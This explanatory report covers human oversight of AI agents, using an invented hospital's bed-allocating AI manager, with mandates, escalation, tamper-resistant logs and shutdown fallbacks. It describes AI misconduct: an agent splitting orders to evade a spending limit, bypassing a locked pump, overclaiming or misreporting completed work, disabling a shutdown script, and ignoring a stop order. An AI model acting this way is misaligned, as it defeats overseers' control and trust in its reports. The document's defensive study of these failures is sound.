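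Hiring enough people to review every decision wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. If reviewers detected 70 per cent of errors, they would catch about four of the six each day. But reviewers also overturn good decisions. If they wrongly changed 1 per cent of the 1,194 correct ones, they would introduce about 12 errors, roughly three times as many as they removed. Assuming all errors were equally serious, full review would do more harm than good once reviewers wrongly overturned more than about one correct decision in 280.

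Human approval is practical for a small number of serious decisions. If the trust required it for 20 decisions a day, such as who gets the last intensive care beds, a manager or doctor could spend 15 minutes on each, or five hours in total. Someone would have to be available at night, and the AI system would have to make the other 1,180 decisions within limits set beforehand.

### Where a second look has helped

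A Swedish breast-screening study is good evidence that adding a person to an AI system can help. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system examine the mammograms of 55,581 women. All three first judged the scans independently, and radiologists then discussed and decided the cases that any of the three had flagged. The AI alone would have found 246 cancers, the two radiologists 250, and the AI with one radiologist 261. The radiologist reached her own answer from the same image rather than approving the AI's, so she and the AI could miss different cancers.

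People can also help when they have information that the system lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores the risk in reports of child abuse or neglect, and hotline staff decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, staff had the caller's account and the family's records. In a later study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of staff decisions with what the model would have done alone. The gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases were investigated would have been 20 per cent under the model, and staff reduced it to 9 per cent. The results for accuracy were more mixed.

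Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people for *Fault Lines* about AI in British public services, mostly where national policy meets local councils. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a care assessment. Copilot produced "something completely different" from the assessment. The social worker noticed because she read the summary, and the interviewee thought the person being assessed might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

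This second-hand anecdote can't show how often social workers catch such errors, because errors in summaries that nobody checks go unnoticed. Lyu and colleagues also report that councils rarely mention error rates or near misses when they discuss their AI tools.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A trust therefore needs to know how good its duty managers are at each kind of decision before it gives them a veto. They probably know more than the AI manager about a confused patient they have just visited, but they may not know more about how many boxes of saline to order for January.

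### When an oversight rule gives false comfort

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made by software alone, some said officials must be free to overrule it, and some required their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, and that the evidence doesn't support this. If people can't spot a faulty algorithm's errors, he argues, requiring them to try makes the algorithm look safe and so helps a government justify using it. The official overseeing it can then be blamed when something goes wrong.

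He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before approving the system.

The Swedish and Pennsylvanian results show that Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people never catch errors. His second argument still holds, because it depends only on people often being unable to catch errors and institutions rarely checking whether they can. The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea". The EU AI Act partly addresses Green's concerns by requiring overseers to have competence and authority. But *Automation bias in the AI Act*, an analysis of the law, finds that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes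 of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. In the invented hospital, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the trust can decide that a duty manager shouldn't have 600 decisions to approve in a shift.

Even an alert reviewer can miss problems that come from the goals a system was given. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy", in which officials review a system's outputs although the choices that matter were built into its aims. He imagines a city that lets one AI system coordinate its traffic, energy, policing and budget. Each decision serves the city's goals and none is clearly wrong, but investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. Someone approving the decisions one at a time would have no reason to stop any of them. At the invented hospital,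 an AI manager told to shorten the average wait could pass every individual check while patients who need isolation rooms waited longer and longer, so the trust would have to question the target itself.

Mitchell and colleagues add that approving an agent's work makes people worse at it over time. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which an operator gets less practice as a machine takes over more of her job, and so is less prepared for the rare emergency when she has to step in.

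Using human approval as feedback could also make an AI system worse. Companies often train and judge agents by whether users approve of their actions. A tired user approves quickly, especially when the summary is short and confident. If the company counts that approval as success, training may favour confident summaries over careful ones, and users will approve the next version's actions with even less scrutiny. An agent could also learn which kinds of mistake its supervisor never checks for.

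*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It relies partly on studies of essay writing and on programmers' complaints about dull work, which provide little evidence about a bed manager's judgement after a year of approving an agent's decisions. The training loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened in a deployed agent. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. The distinction is fair but doesn't rule out adaptation. Measurements of lost skill, which come mainly from medicine, matter most when people have to take over completely.

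Some hospital staff expect supervising AI to be a burden. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Both groups thought AI agents could save time on documentation, scheduling and coordination. But many expected their work to shift to checking what the system had done, which the researchers call "second-order workload". One nurse worried that she would never feel finished, because the system would keep running after her shift and she would still be thinking about whether to step in. She also said the danger was that "people stop questioning the system because it usually works."

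The interviewees had volunteered, and they were mostly describing what they expected from systems they hadn't used, so the study doesn't show how much checking an AI manager would require. It does identify burdens that a trust could easily leave out of its budget. If an AI manager saves a ward 60 minutes of paperwork a day and the nurses spend 45 minutes checking it, the ward gains 15 minutes, possibly with more stress. Several interviewees also wanted clear limits on what the system could do, and one nurse wanted to know what she could do if she disagreed with it. A trust could give her a number to call and promise that nobody would penalise her for a mistaken objection.

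### Ways to make approval work better

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to support the person checking and recommend using several together. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and most of it comes from other kinds of work.

A deliberate pause makes the reviewer think before she can click. The system might hold back its answer until she requests it, make her wait, or prompt her to say what would change her mind. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such methods online with 199 people, who had to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. People using these methods followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed many. They also disliked the most effective methods most. Pauses mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and a duty manager at the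 end of a night shift may not be one of them. At the invented hospital, a 30-second pause on every decision would take up ten hours a day, so the trust could use pauses only for the few decisions that need approval.

Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first should prevent anchoring. The Swedish study is encouraging, since its radiologists and AI system initially read the scans independently, but a smaller experiment shows a drawback. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system and asked some of them to record a provisional answer before seeing its findings. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They seem to have become attached to the answers they had written down. When allocating the last intensive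 care bed, the trust could have a doctor rank the patients before she sees the AI manager's ranking, and bring in a second doctor whenever the two rankings differ.

Breaks and rotation are meant to keep reviewers alert. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour. It is less clear that this matters among professionals. In an English trial with nearly 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) changed the order in which the second of two readers examined a batch of mammograms, so that the two wouldn't both be tired for the same scans. The cancer detection rate was 0.88 per cent with the change and 0.87 per cent without it. The trial didn't test breaks, and its readers were examining images rather than approving a machine's proposals, so it doesn't show that breaks are useless. Rotation is easier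 to defend on other grounds, because a duty manager who spends one shift a week allocating beds herself will know the wards better when she returns to checking.

Training is the easiest remedy for institutions to buy, but the Pakistani trial suggests that it isn't enough. The Omnibus also relaxed the EU's training requirement. Providers and operating bodies must now support the development of their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

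A trust could also watch for signs that reviewers have stopped reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A falling rate of disagreement could mean that the AI manager has improved or that the duty manager has stopped checking, and the 91 per cent agreement in Utah's prescription pilot is ambiguous in the same way. This monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If managers use the figures to judge a reviewer's performance, she may leave each decision open for two minutes without reading it.

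A hospital trust can test a reviewer by adding decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' luggage. The evidence comes mainly from visual searches. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare targets afterwards.

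At the invented hospital, the trust could add two planted errors to the 60 decisions that the duty managers check each day. After 30 days it would have 60 results. If the managers had caught 42 of the planted errors, their detection rate would probably lie between 58 and 82 per cent, and the trust could judge whether the 70 per cent in its calculations was realistic. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including mundane ones such as a bed that looks free although its patient is still waiting for a lift home. Planted errors are harmless if managers check decisions afterwards. If managers approve decisions before they take effect, the system would have to cancel any approved planted error before a porter came to move the patient.

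## Setting limits in advance, escalating exceptions and inspecting the record

If people at the invented hospital can properly approve only about 20 serious decisions a day, the AI manager has to make the other 1,180 without their approval. The trust can still influence these decisions by writing a mandate beforehand and checking afterwards what the AI manager did. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight.

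### Before, during and after the work

Baum and colleagues divide the work into three phases. In the specification phase, the person delegating writes a mandate, which they call a "normative agenda". In the runtime phase, the agent plans and acts within it. In the inspection phase, the person checks the record of the agent's actions against the mandate and revises the mandate for the next round. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should make the mandate more precise.

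The phases draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which goes back to his work on remotely operated undersea machines in the 1970s. In this theory, a machine's human supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Baum and colleagues rely less on monitoring, which people do badly over long periods, and more on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. They note that Sheridan's theory suits physical systems in which it is clear whether the machine did its job. A hospital often can't tell as easily whether a bed went to the right patient, so its mandate also has to define what makes an allocation right.

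A mandate is useful only if it affects what the AI manager does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made this a condition of "meaningful human control" in 2018. By their definition, a system tracks a person's reason if changing the reason would change what the system does. The trust could test this by raising the priority of patients who need isolation rooms in a copy of its system. If the bed plan stayed the same, the AI manager would not be tracking that priority, even if the plan looked sensible.

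A system can track the immediate reasons for an action and miss the broader ones. A self-driving car might brake and merge correctly while ignoring its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. At the hospital, there could be a good reason for each night transfer, but the week's transfers together could go against something the nurses care about, such as letting confused patients sleep. Baum and colleagues add that the system should track the reasons that come with a person's role. A chief executive may want waiting times to look good before an inspection, but her role requires her to give beds to those with the greatest medical need, so the mandate should require that too.

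### A specimen mandate

This mandate would suit the hypothetical hospital once its AI manager had reached the final stage of its powers. The sums and times are illustrative.

1. Aims, in order of priority
   - Give the next suitable bed to the patient at greatest risk from waiting, using the priority that a clinician has set.
   - Keep every ward at or above its minimum number of nurses.
   - Hold at least five days' stock of essential supplies.
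   - Save money, if this sets back none of the aims above.
2. Forbidden actions
   - Do not allocate an intensive care bed without approval, change a clinician's priority or discharge a patient.
   - Do not move a patient or change a shift before telling the duty manager and the nurse concerned.
   - Do not dismiss, discipline or rank staff.
   - Do not split an order or move money between budgets to stay within a limit.
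   - Do not change this mandate, your own permissions or the log.
3. Spending limits
   - Spend no more than £2,000 on one order or £15,000 in one day, and buy only from approved suppliers.
   - Sign no contract longer than 30 days.
4. Escalation conditions: stop and ask the duty manager if
   - a record you need is missing, is more than two hours old or conflicts with another record;
   - a patient has waited six hours for a bed, or you have passed over the same patient three times;
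   - a nurse, patient or relative objects;
   - you would move more than a tenth of a ward's beds or nursing hours in a week;
   - following the order of aims would badly set back a lower one, or no rule covers the case.
   - If nobody answers within 15 minutes, ring the on-call manager and leave patients where they are. If a patient is getting worse, call a doctor at once.
5. Records to keep
   - For each decision, record the time, the facts and their source, the rule you applied, what you did, proof that it took effect, and whom you told.
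   - Record refused and failed attempts as well.

Baum and colleagues expect a mandate to contain purposes, boundaries, escalation conditions and "considerations", the broader reasons that should guide choices the rules leave open. The specimen contains almost no considerations. The trust couldn't list them all at the start, and Baum and colleagues don't ask it to, because people often discover what they expect only when something goes wrong. After a month, an inspection might show that most night transfers involved confused patients, because those patients rarely objected. The trust could then add: "Avoid moving a confused patient at night unless a sicker patient needs the bed." Baum and colleagues favour reasons like this, which usually hold but can give way to stronger ones. A flat ban on moving confused patients at night could leave the sicker patient in a corridor.

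The AI manager would still have to recognise that a patient is confused, and the only sign might be a nurse's note that she keeps asking for her late husband. Baum and colleagues cite Kilov and colleagues (2025), who found that language models handle tidy ethical cases well but struggle to pick out what matters from a mass of detail.

Inspecting the record also reveals choices that the mandate left open and gives the people affected a chance to object. The duty manager could review escalated decisions at the end of each shift, ward managers could look for patterns every week, and the board could reconsider the order of aims each quarter.

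### Choosing when the AI manager must ask

Suppose the escalation conditions send 100 of the day's 1,200 decisions to a person, and these include four of the six errors. At two minutes each, the duty managers need 200 minutes to review them. If they recognise 70 per cent of the errors they see, they find 2.8 a day. If they instead check 60 random decisions, they take 120 minutes and find 0.21 errors. They therefore find eight times as many errors per hour by reviewing escalated decisions as by checking random ones.

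The duty managers would also add fewer errors than if they reviewed everything. If they wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the 96 correct decisions they see, they add about one error a day, compared with 12 under full review. Of the original six errors, 3.2 would remain, because the managers would miss 1.2 of the four they see and the other two would never reach them.

These results depend on the conditions picking out the decisions most likely to be wrong. The table shows what happens when they don't.

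| Escalation conditions | Decisions sent to a person | Errors among them | Errors found | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 100 | 4 | 2.8 | 200 minutes |
| No better than chance | 100 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 200 minutes |
| Too narrow | 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 20 minutes |
| Too broad | 600 | 5 | 3.5 | 1,200 minutes |

If the conditions are no better than chance, they would do net harm, because the managers would still introduce about one error a day but remove only about one every three days. Conditions that are too broad would require 20 hours of review, and the two people doing it have only 16 hours between them.

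A more dangerous mistake is to rely on the AI manager to flag its own uncertainty. If it misread the discharge rule, it could make 240 wrong decisions in a day without flagging any of them. The conditions for escalation need to include facts that don't depend on its judgement. For example, the system could stop a transfer if the pharmacy still had medicines waiting for the patient whose bed the AI manager was about to reassign.

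The trust also needs to check a random 60 of the 1,100 decisions that nobody escalates, mainly to catch repeated mistakes such as the misread rule. Over several months, it could compare the error rates of escalated and unescalated decisions. If the escalated ones were wrong no more often, the trust would know that its conditions for escalation were useless. Reviewing the escalated decisions, the sample and the 20 serious decisions that always need approval would take 10 hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day.

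The specimen also has a flaw in its night cover. If escalations arrive evenly, about 33 of the 100 will come during the eight hours without a duty manager, and the on-call manager will get about four calls an hour. The trust would have to pay for a third shift or let the AI manager hold questions that can safely wait until morning.

### Four ways this can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four kinds of failure, which need different repairs. In a specification failure, the mandate leaves out something important. For example, a dairy farmer might tell an AI system to raise milk yield and cut feed costs, but not mention lameness. The system might then keep lame cows in the milking herd because they still give milk. The farmer is accountable for the omission because the system did what she asked.

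A translation failure occurs when the mandate is sound but the system can't turn it into something the agent can follow. A water company might tell its AI manager to protect the supply to people on home dialysis during a shortage. If the software can store only one minimum pressure for each district, it can't record the instruction about individual homes, and the AI manager may cut pressure to a dialysis patient's home. Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable for this kind of failure, although the water company could have found it by testing the system with a dialysis patient's address before launch.

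In a compliance failure, the system has the right rule but the agent breaks it. Suppose a farm's mandate forbids pumping from a river when the flow is low. In a dry week, the AI manager finds the main pump locked and starts another one through the maintenance controls. The provider is again accountable, because it designed the safeguards that should have stopped the agent.

An inspection failure occurs when nobody properly compares the agent's record with the mandate. A power company's AI manager might have a good reason for each decision about where to send repair crews after a storm, yet send them to the same rural district last in five storms running. The human managers are at fault if they skipped their reviews, but the fault lies in the system's design if the district was missing from the log or buried in 100,000 lines.

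A customer without water or power can't tell these failures apart, and the company may struggle to do so too. To distinguish them, it would need every version of the mandate, a copy of what the software loaded, the log of actions, and a note of who reviewed the log and when.

### The appearance of control

A trust could do all this on paper and still control very little. Mandates, minutes and revision histories can impress a regulator even if nobody uses them. Baum and colleagues accept that their method could be followed only for show, but reply that three of its features make the pretence easier to spot. A proper mandate includes reasons and exceptions as well as rules. A proper inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. The person who delegated must answer for harm whether or not she did the paperwork.

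This reply is only partly convincing, because a consultant can write reasons and exceptions as easily as rules. An inspector would learn more by checking how the mandate had changed. The hypothetical hospital's AI manager makes 438,000 decisions a year, so if the trust made no revisions in a year, either the first draft was unusually good or nobody was reading the record.

Baum and colleagues also set three conditions for the system. It must be able to hold reasons with exceptions, produce a record that a person can compare with the mandate, and adopt revisions quickly and reliably. They doubt that present agents meet these conditions, partly because Shapira and colleagues (2026) found 11 kinds of failure when they tried to make live agents misbehave. If a high-risk system can't meet the conditions, Baum and colleagues think the operating body should wait until one can, though many short-staffed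 hospitals won't welcome this advice.

Their account assumes that one person delegates and supervises, and they say it would need further work to cover an institution. At the hypothetical hospital, the finance director and the chief nurse might rank the aims differently, and each might assume the other was reading the log.

### The organisation behind the mandate

Public bodies usually split this work between departments. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) lists five tasks for a body that uses AI agents: assigning responsibility across every department an agent affects, keeping the agent's activity visible, testing it before launch, protecting it against attack, and arranging independent audits. Bed allocation at the invented hospital involves nursing, pharmacy, IT and finance, so none of these departments could do all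 five alone.

The researchers interviewed six officials from six German agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, whose powers included vetoing projects. Project teams consulted these units at particular moments, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and oversight generally ended after approval. Relations between the teams and the units could be hostile, and some officials said they scaled back their plans before consulting the units. Only one official mentioned a body with formal authority over AI.

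One-off approval works best for a system that stays the same. Suppose the invented hospital's data protection officer approves the AI manager in March. By June, nurses are using it to swap shifts, it has started reading pharmacy records, and the provider has replaced the underlying model. Each change might seem too small to need a new approval. The AI manager also makes decisions so often that staff couldn't refer every unusual one to another department.

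Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the department whose work an agent does should supervise it day to day, while a central unit coordinates the departments. They would keep some central oversight because an agent may influence the judgement of the people who work with it. Their interviewees warned that staff outside digital units had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and saw extra supervision as a burden. Officials who had worked in mixed teams, where oversight specialists helped run the project, reported better results.

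Six interviews can't show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited all six officials through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so the officials were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Because the officials described oversight of existing digital projects, the conclusions about agents are partly inference. The researchers caution against applying the results directly to other countries, and they didn't examine how public bodies work with private suppliers, which a hospital would depend on.

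### What the log must contain

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares three kinds of record that an AI agent leaves: its plan, its report, and a log of the actions it carried out through its tools. The agent writes the plan and the report itself, so a trust should take the log from the software that performs the actions rather than ask the AI manager to write it from memory.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an auditor needs answers to five questions. The table applies them to a patient's move between wards.

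| Question | Example | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A patient moved from ward 3 to ward 5 | The patient's number, both wards, the time, and confirmation from the bed system |
| In what context? | The AI manager tried ward 4 first, and a nurse objected | Refused, failed and repeated attempts |
| Did it follow the rules? | It had to tell the nurse before the move | The time of the notice as well as the time of the move |
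| Who was responsible? | A clinician set the priority, and a duty manager saw the notice | Names, and the versions of the mandate and the model |
| Can anyone trust the record? | Somebody may have changed an entry | Protection against alteration |

One missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. If the log omits the time of the notice, an auditor can't tell whether the AI manager told the nurse first, however much else the log records. Before launch, the trust could check which log entry would reveal a breach of each rule in the mandate.

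Refused attempts matter to an auditor because an action that looks proper may be a way round a limit. If the system blocks an order for £2,600 and the AI manager then places two for £1,300, the log of successful orders contains nothing suspicious, but the refusal gives the auditor a reason to look closer.

Most agents keep their log in a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. Nian and colleagues describe increasing levels of protection. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. A stronger version gives each entry a code calculated from its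 contents and the previous entry's code, so if someone changes an entry, the codes that follow no longer match. Digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the hospital's system.

This protection needn't slow the hospital down. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, software that checks each action before an agent carries it out and writes a signed record. The check typically added 8.3 milliseconds to each action, or about ten seconds a day at the invented hospital if each decision took one action. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a test but also flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, the duty managers would get about 14 false alarms a day. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the test doesn't show how well Aegis would stop attacks they hadn't thought of.

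*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log an agent's written reasoning, including the plans it rejected. A duty manager can use this reasoning as a clue to why the agent acted, but not as proof, because a model's account of how it reached a decision can be wrong.

A hospital's log would also contain a lot of private information. The trust could record a patient's number and a link to the medical record instead of copying the notes, and limit who can open the link. But if it left too much out of the log, an auditor couldn't tell why one patient got a bed before another.

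### Why the AI manager's own report needs checking

An agent's report can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with anything. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave AI agents collections of files to review, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. They tested 12 models over 1,140 runs and checked each run's record to see which files the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had read a single distinctive line.

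In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent missed at least one file. Its final report was misleading in 80.4 per cent of those runs, because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. All the files fitted within each model's context window, so limited memory doesn't explain the omissions. Nobody had pressured the agents or told them to deceive.

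The figures come from coding agents on review tasks, and another AI model judged the claims in their reports, so they don't predict how often an AI manager's daily summary would mislead a hospital. But they suggest that a trust shouldn't accept "I checked all 400 beds" without seeing which bed records the AI manager opened.

People who use agents at work describe similar problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analyses failures that users reported, and in 10.3 per cent of its data the agent had misrepresented what it did. One agent said it had updated 15 files but had left one unchanged. People mostly post about agents that go wrong, so this percentage doesn't measure how often agents misrepresent their work across all tasks.

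*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes misleading reports in which an agent did take an action but claimed a wider result for it. For example, an AI manager that reports "saline restocked" may only have sent an order. A better report would state that the manager ordered 40 boxes, the supplier confirmed 25 and none had arrived, with a link to the confirmation. An agent could also record "reply to the ward" as its top priority every six hours for a week without replying, so the log needs to separate decisions from completed actions.

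### What an independent auditor can examine

Before launch, an auditor can read the AI manager's mandate, settings and code, and check that the system will log every important action, but she can't yet know how the manager will behave. After a failure, an auditor has to rely on what was logged. Nian and colleagues describe a method for working out which agent wrote which part of a text when the log is missing. In tests with every agent's name removed, it identified the right one only 22 to 24 per cent of the time, and it can't detect whether an agent broke a rule.

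Even a log that looks complete needs to be checked against other records. At the hypothetical hospital, an auditor could pick 50 logged purchases and look for the matching payments and deliveries. She could then pick 50 payments from the bank statement and look for them in the log, to find purchases it had left out.

She could also rerun past decisions on a copy of the system with one fact changed. Changing a patient's postcode shouldn't affect who gets a bed, but changing their clinical priority often should. She would have to run each case several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the provider had withdrawn the version that made last winter's decisions, she couldn't rerun them.

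The provider holds much of what an auditor might want, including the model and its training data. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that auditing one application may require evaluating the underlying model and its provider's practices, which are often opaque. In 2025, Schmitz and colleagues found no well-established framework for auditing agents, so an auditor might have no standard to cite if a provider refused her access. A trust has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it could make the contract conditional on access to the full logs, earlier model versions and the provider's own test results.

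## Stopping the AI manager and running the institution without it

Suppose an auditor finds that the invented hospital's AI manager has been misreading the discharge rule for a week. The trust should take bed allocation away from it at once. But patients will keep arriving, and if nobody is ready to assign them beds, stopping the AI manager could do more harm than its mistake. A hospital therefore needs a fallback, a prepared way of running without the AI manager. So does a farm or a waterworks, because cows still need milking and water still needs pumping while engineers look for a fault.

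The fallback also has to work when the AI manager stops without anyone deciding to stop it. A power cut, a cyberattack or a failure at the provider could shut it down without warning at 3 a.m.

### Who can stop it, and when

On every shift, one named person should have the power to stop the AI manager without asking anyone. At the invented hospital, this would be the duty manager, or the on-call manager at night. If she first had to spend half an hour reaching the chief executive, the AI manager would make about 25 more decisions. The trust should also promise not to punish her for an honest mistake, or she may wait until she is certain that stopping it is right.

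With written criteria, she doesn't have to settle the question during a crisis. The trust might tell her to stop bed allocation if the bed list and a physical count differ by more than five beds, if one day's sample contains two errors with the same cause, or if the AI manager breaks its mandate even once. Software can apply some criteria by itself. For example, if the log stops recording, the software can suspend the AI manager's powers until someone finds out why.

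The duty manager also needs separate switches for turning off the AI manager's control of beds, rotas and purchasing, since a fault in one may not affect the others. Instead of turning it off, she could limit it to making proposals, but only if she still trusts its data, because a bed plan based on a misread rule would mislead the people who had just taken over.

None of these switches should depend on the AI manager's cooperation. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails carried on after she told it to stop. In experiments that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2025, some language models disabled a script that was due to shut down the computer they were using before they finished a set of simple maths problems. The setting was artificial, and newer models may behave differently. A hospital can avoid the problem by using controls outside the AI manager to cut off its access to the bed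 system, payments and email.

Cutting the AI manager's access stops new actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. A supplier may already be packing an order, and a porter may be halfway to ward 5 with a patient. The duty manager therefore needs a list of everything the AI manager has started and not finished.

### A safe state for each process

Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition in which a process can do the least harm. A circular saw is safest switched off, but most processes an AI manager runs are safest when they continue in a simpler way. The table lists suggested safe states for several processes, with times that are rough judgements.

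| Process | Safe state | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Bed allocation | Patients stay where they are, and staff place emergencies from a printed list | About an hour before someone must make new decisions |
| Staff rota | The last published rota stands, and ward managers fill gaps by phone | Until the next unfilled shift |
| Hospital supplies | Suppliers repeat last month's deliveries | Several days |
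| Livestock ventilation | A separate thermostat runs the fans, and vents open if the power fails | Hours, or less in hot weather |
| Robotic milking | The robots keep milking on fixed settings | Days, if someone watches the herd |
| Pumping station | Level switches in the tank start and stop the pumps | Days, at a higher electricity cost |

Several of these rely on protective devices that work without the AI manager, such as a float switch that starts a pump when the water gets too low. Each device needs its own sensor and power supply. A backup chlorine controller that reads the same stuck sensor as the AI manager will make the same mistake.

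### Official guidance for utilities

Utilities can draw on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with Australia's cyber agency and partners in five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators. Under the guidance's four principles, owners should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, check whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

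The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," by which they mean the physical safety of people and property. They think large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. A water company could still let an AI manager buy chlorine, but by this advice it shouldn't let a language model decide how much is safe to put in the water.

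The agencies want an AI system to fail without disrupting critical operations. An operator should decide in advance how poor the system's performance can get before ordinary automation or manual control takes over. Its emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Its contract with the supplier should let it turn AI features on or off, and it should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in, through which a fault could reach the pumps.

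Staff also need to be able to tell when the AI is wrong. The guidance recommends training them to check its output against other sensors or their own senses, for example by feeling whether a machine is vibrating.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how many people a utility should keep or how often they should practise. Its worked example is an easy case because the system predicts when a generator will need maintenance and can only read the plant's data. For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice and advise keeping a person in the loop. That person would be as prone to approval fatigue as a duty manager, so the automatic return to ordinary controls is more dependable.

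### When hospitals lost their computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers failed and staff switched to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

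Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found disruption at at least 759 American hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that they identified 1,098 affected services, of which 239 were for patients, 169 supported hospital operations, 58 supported research and 632 fell outside those groups. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers hadn't verified their findings with the hospitals. The researchers counted disrupted services rather than injured patients, so their study can't show how well the fallbacks protected patients. Digital Health Insights gives an estimate that the outage cost American health care nearly $2 billion.

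Hospitals had installed CrowdStrike's software to protect their computers, not to manage anything, and few fallback plans would have listed it as something that could cut off access to a ward's records. The crash also disabled the screens staff might have used to look up what to do. An AI manager's fallback could fail in the same way if the instructions and the current bed list exist only on the hospital's network.

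The hypothetical hospital could print its bed list, clinical priorities, rota, unfinished orders and phone numbers every hour. At 50 decisions an hour, a four-hour-old list could be 200 decisions out of date. The trust could also keep a copy on a few battery-powered laptops that don't receive the same updates as the hospital's other systems.

Restarting the AI manager also takes work. After the outage, Mass General Brigham's staff rushed to bring their electronic records up to date. If the invented hospital's staff made 400 decisions on paper and each took a minute to enter, the typing would take almost seven hours of staff time. An AI manager that restarted before they finished could assign new patients to occupied beds. Someone should first walk round and check which beds are occupied, and the AI manager should only make proposals until its list matches what they found.

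### A farm without its data

Swiss newspapers reported in 2024 that hackers had locked the computer attached to a dairy farmer's milking robot and demanded $10,000. The robot could still milk the cows, but the farmer lost the data it had collected, including the records he used to follow their pregnancies. Without the data, he didn't realise in time that something was wrong with one pregnancy, and he couldn't save the calf or the cow.

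The machine had a safe state, but the animals still suffered because the information had no backup. A calendar on the barn wall with each cow's due date might have been enough. The attack also shows that a fallback can seem adequate for hours or days and then fail to meet a need that nobody had listed.

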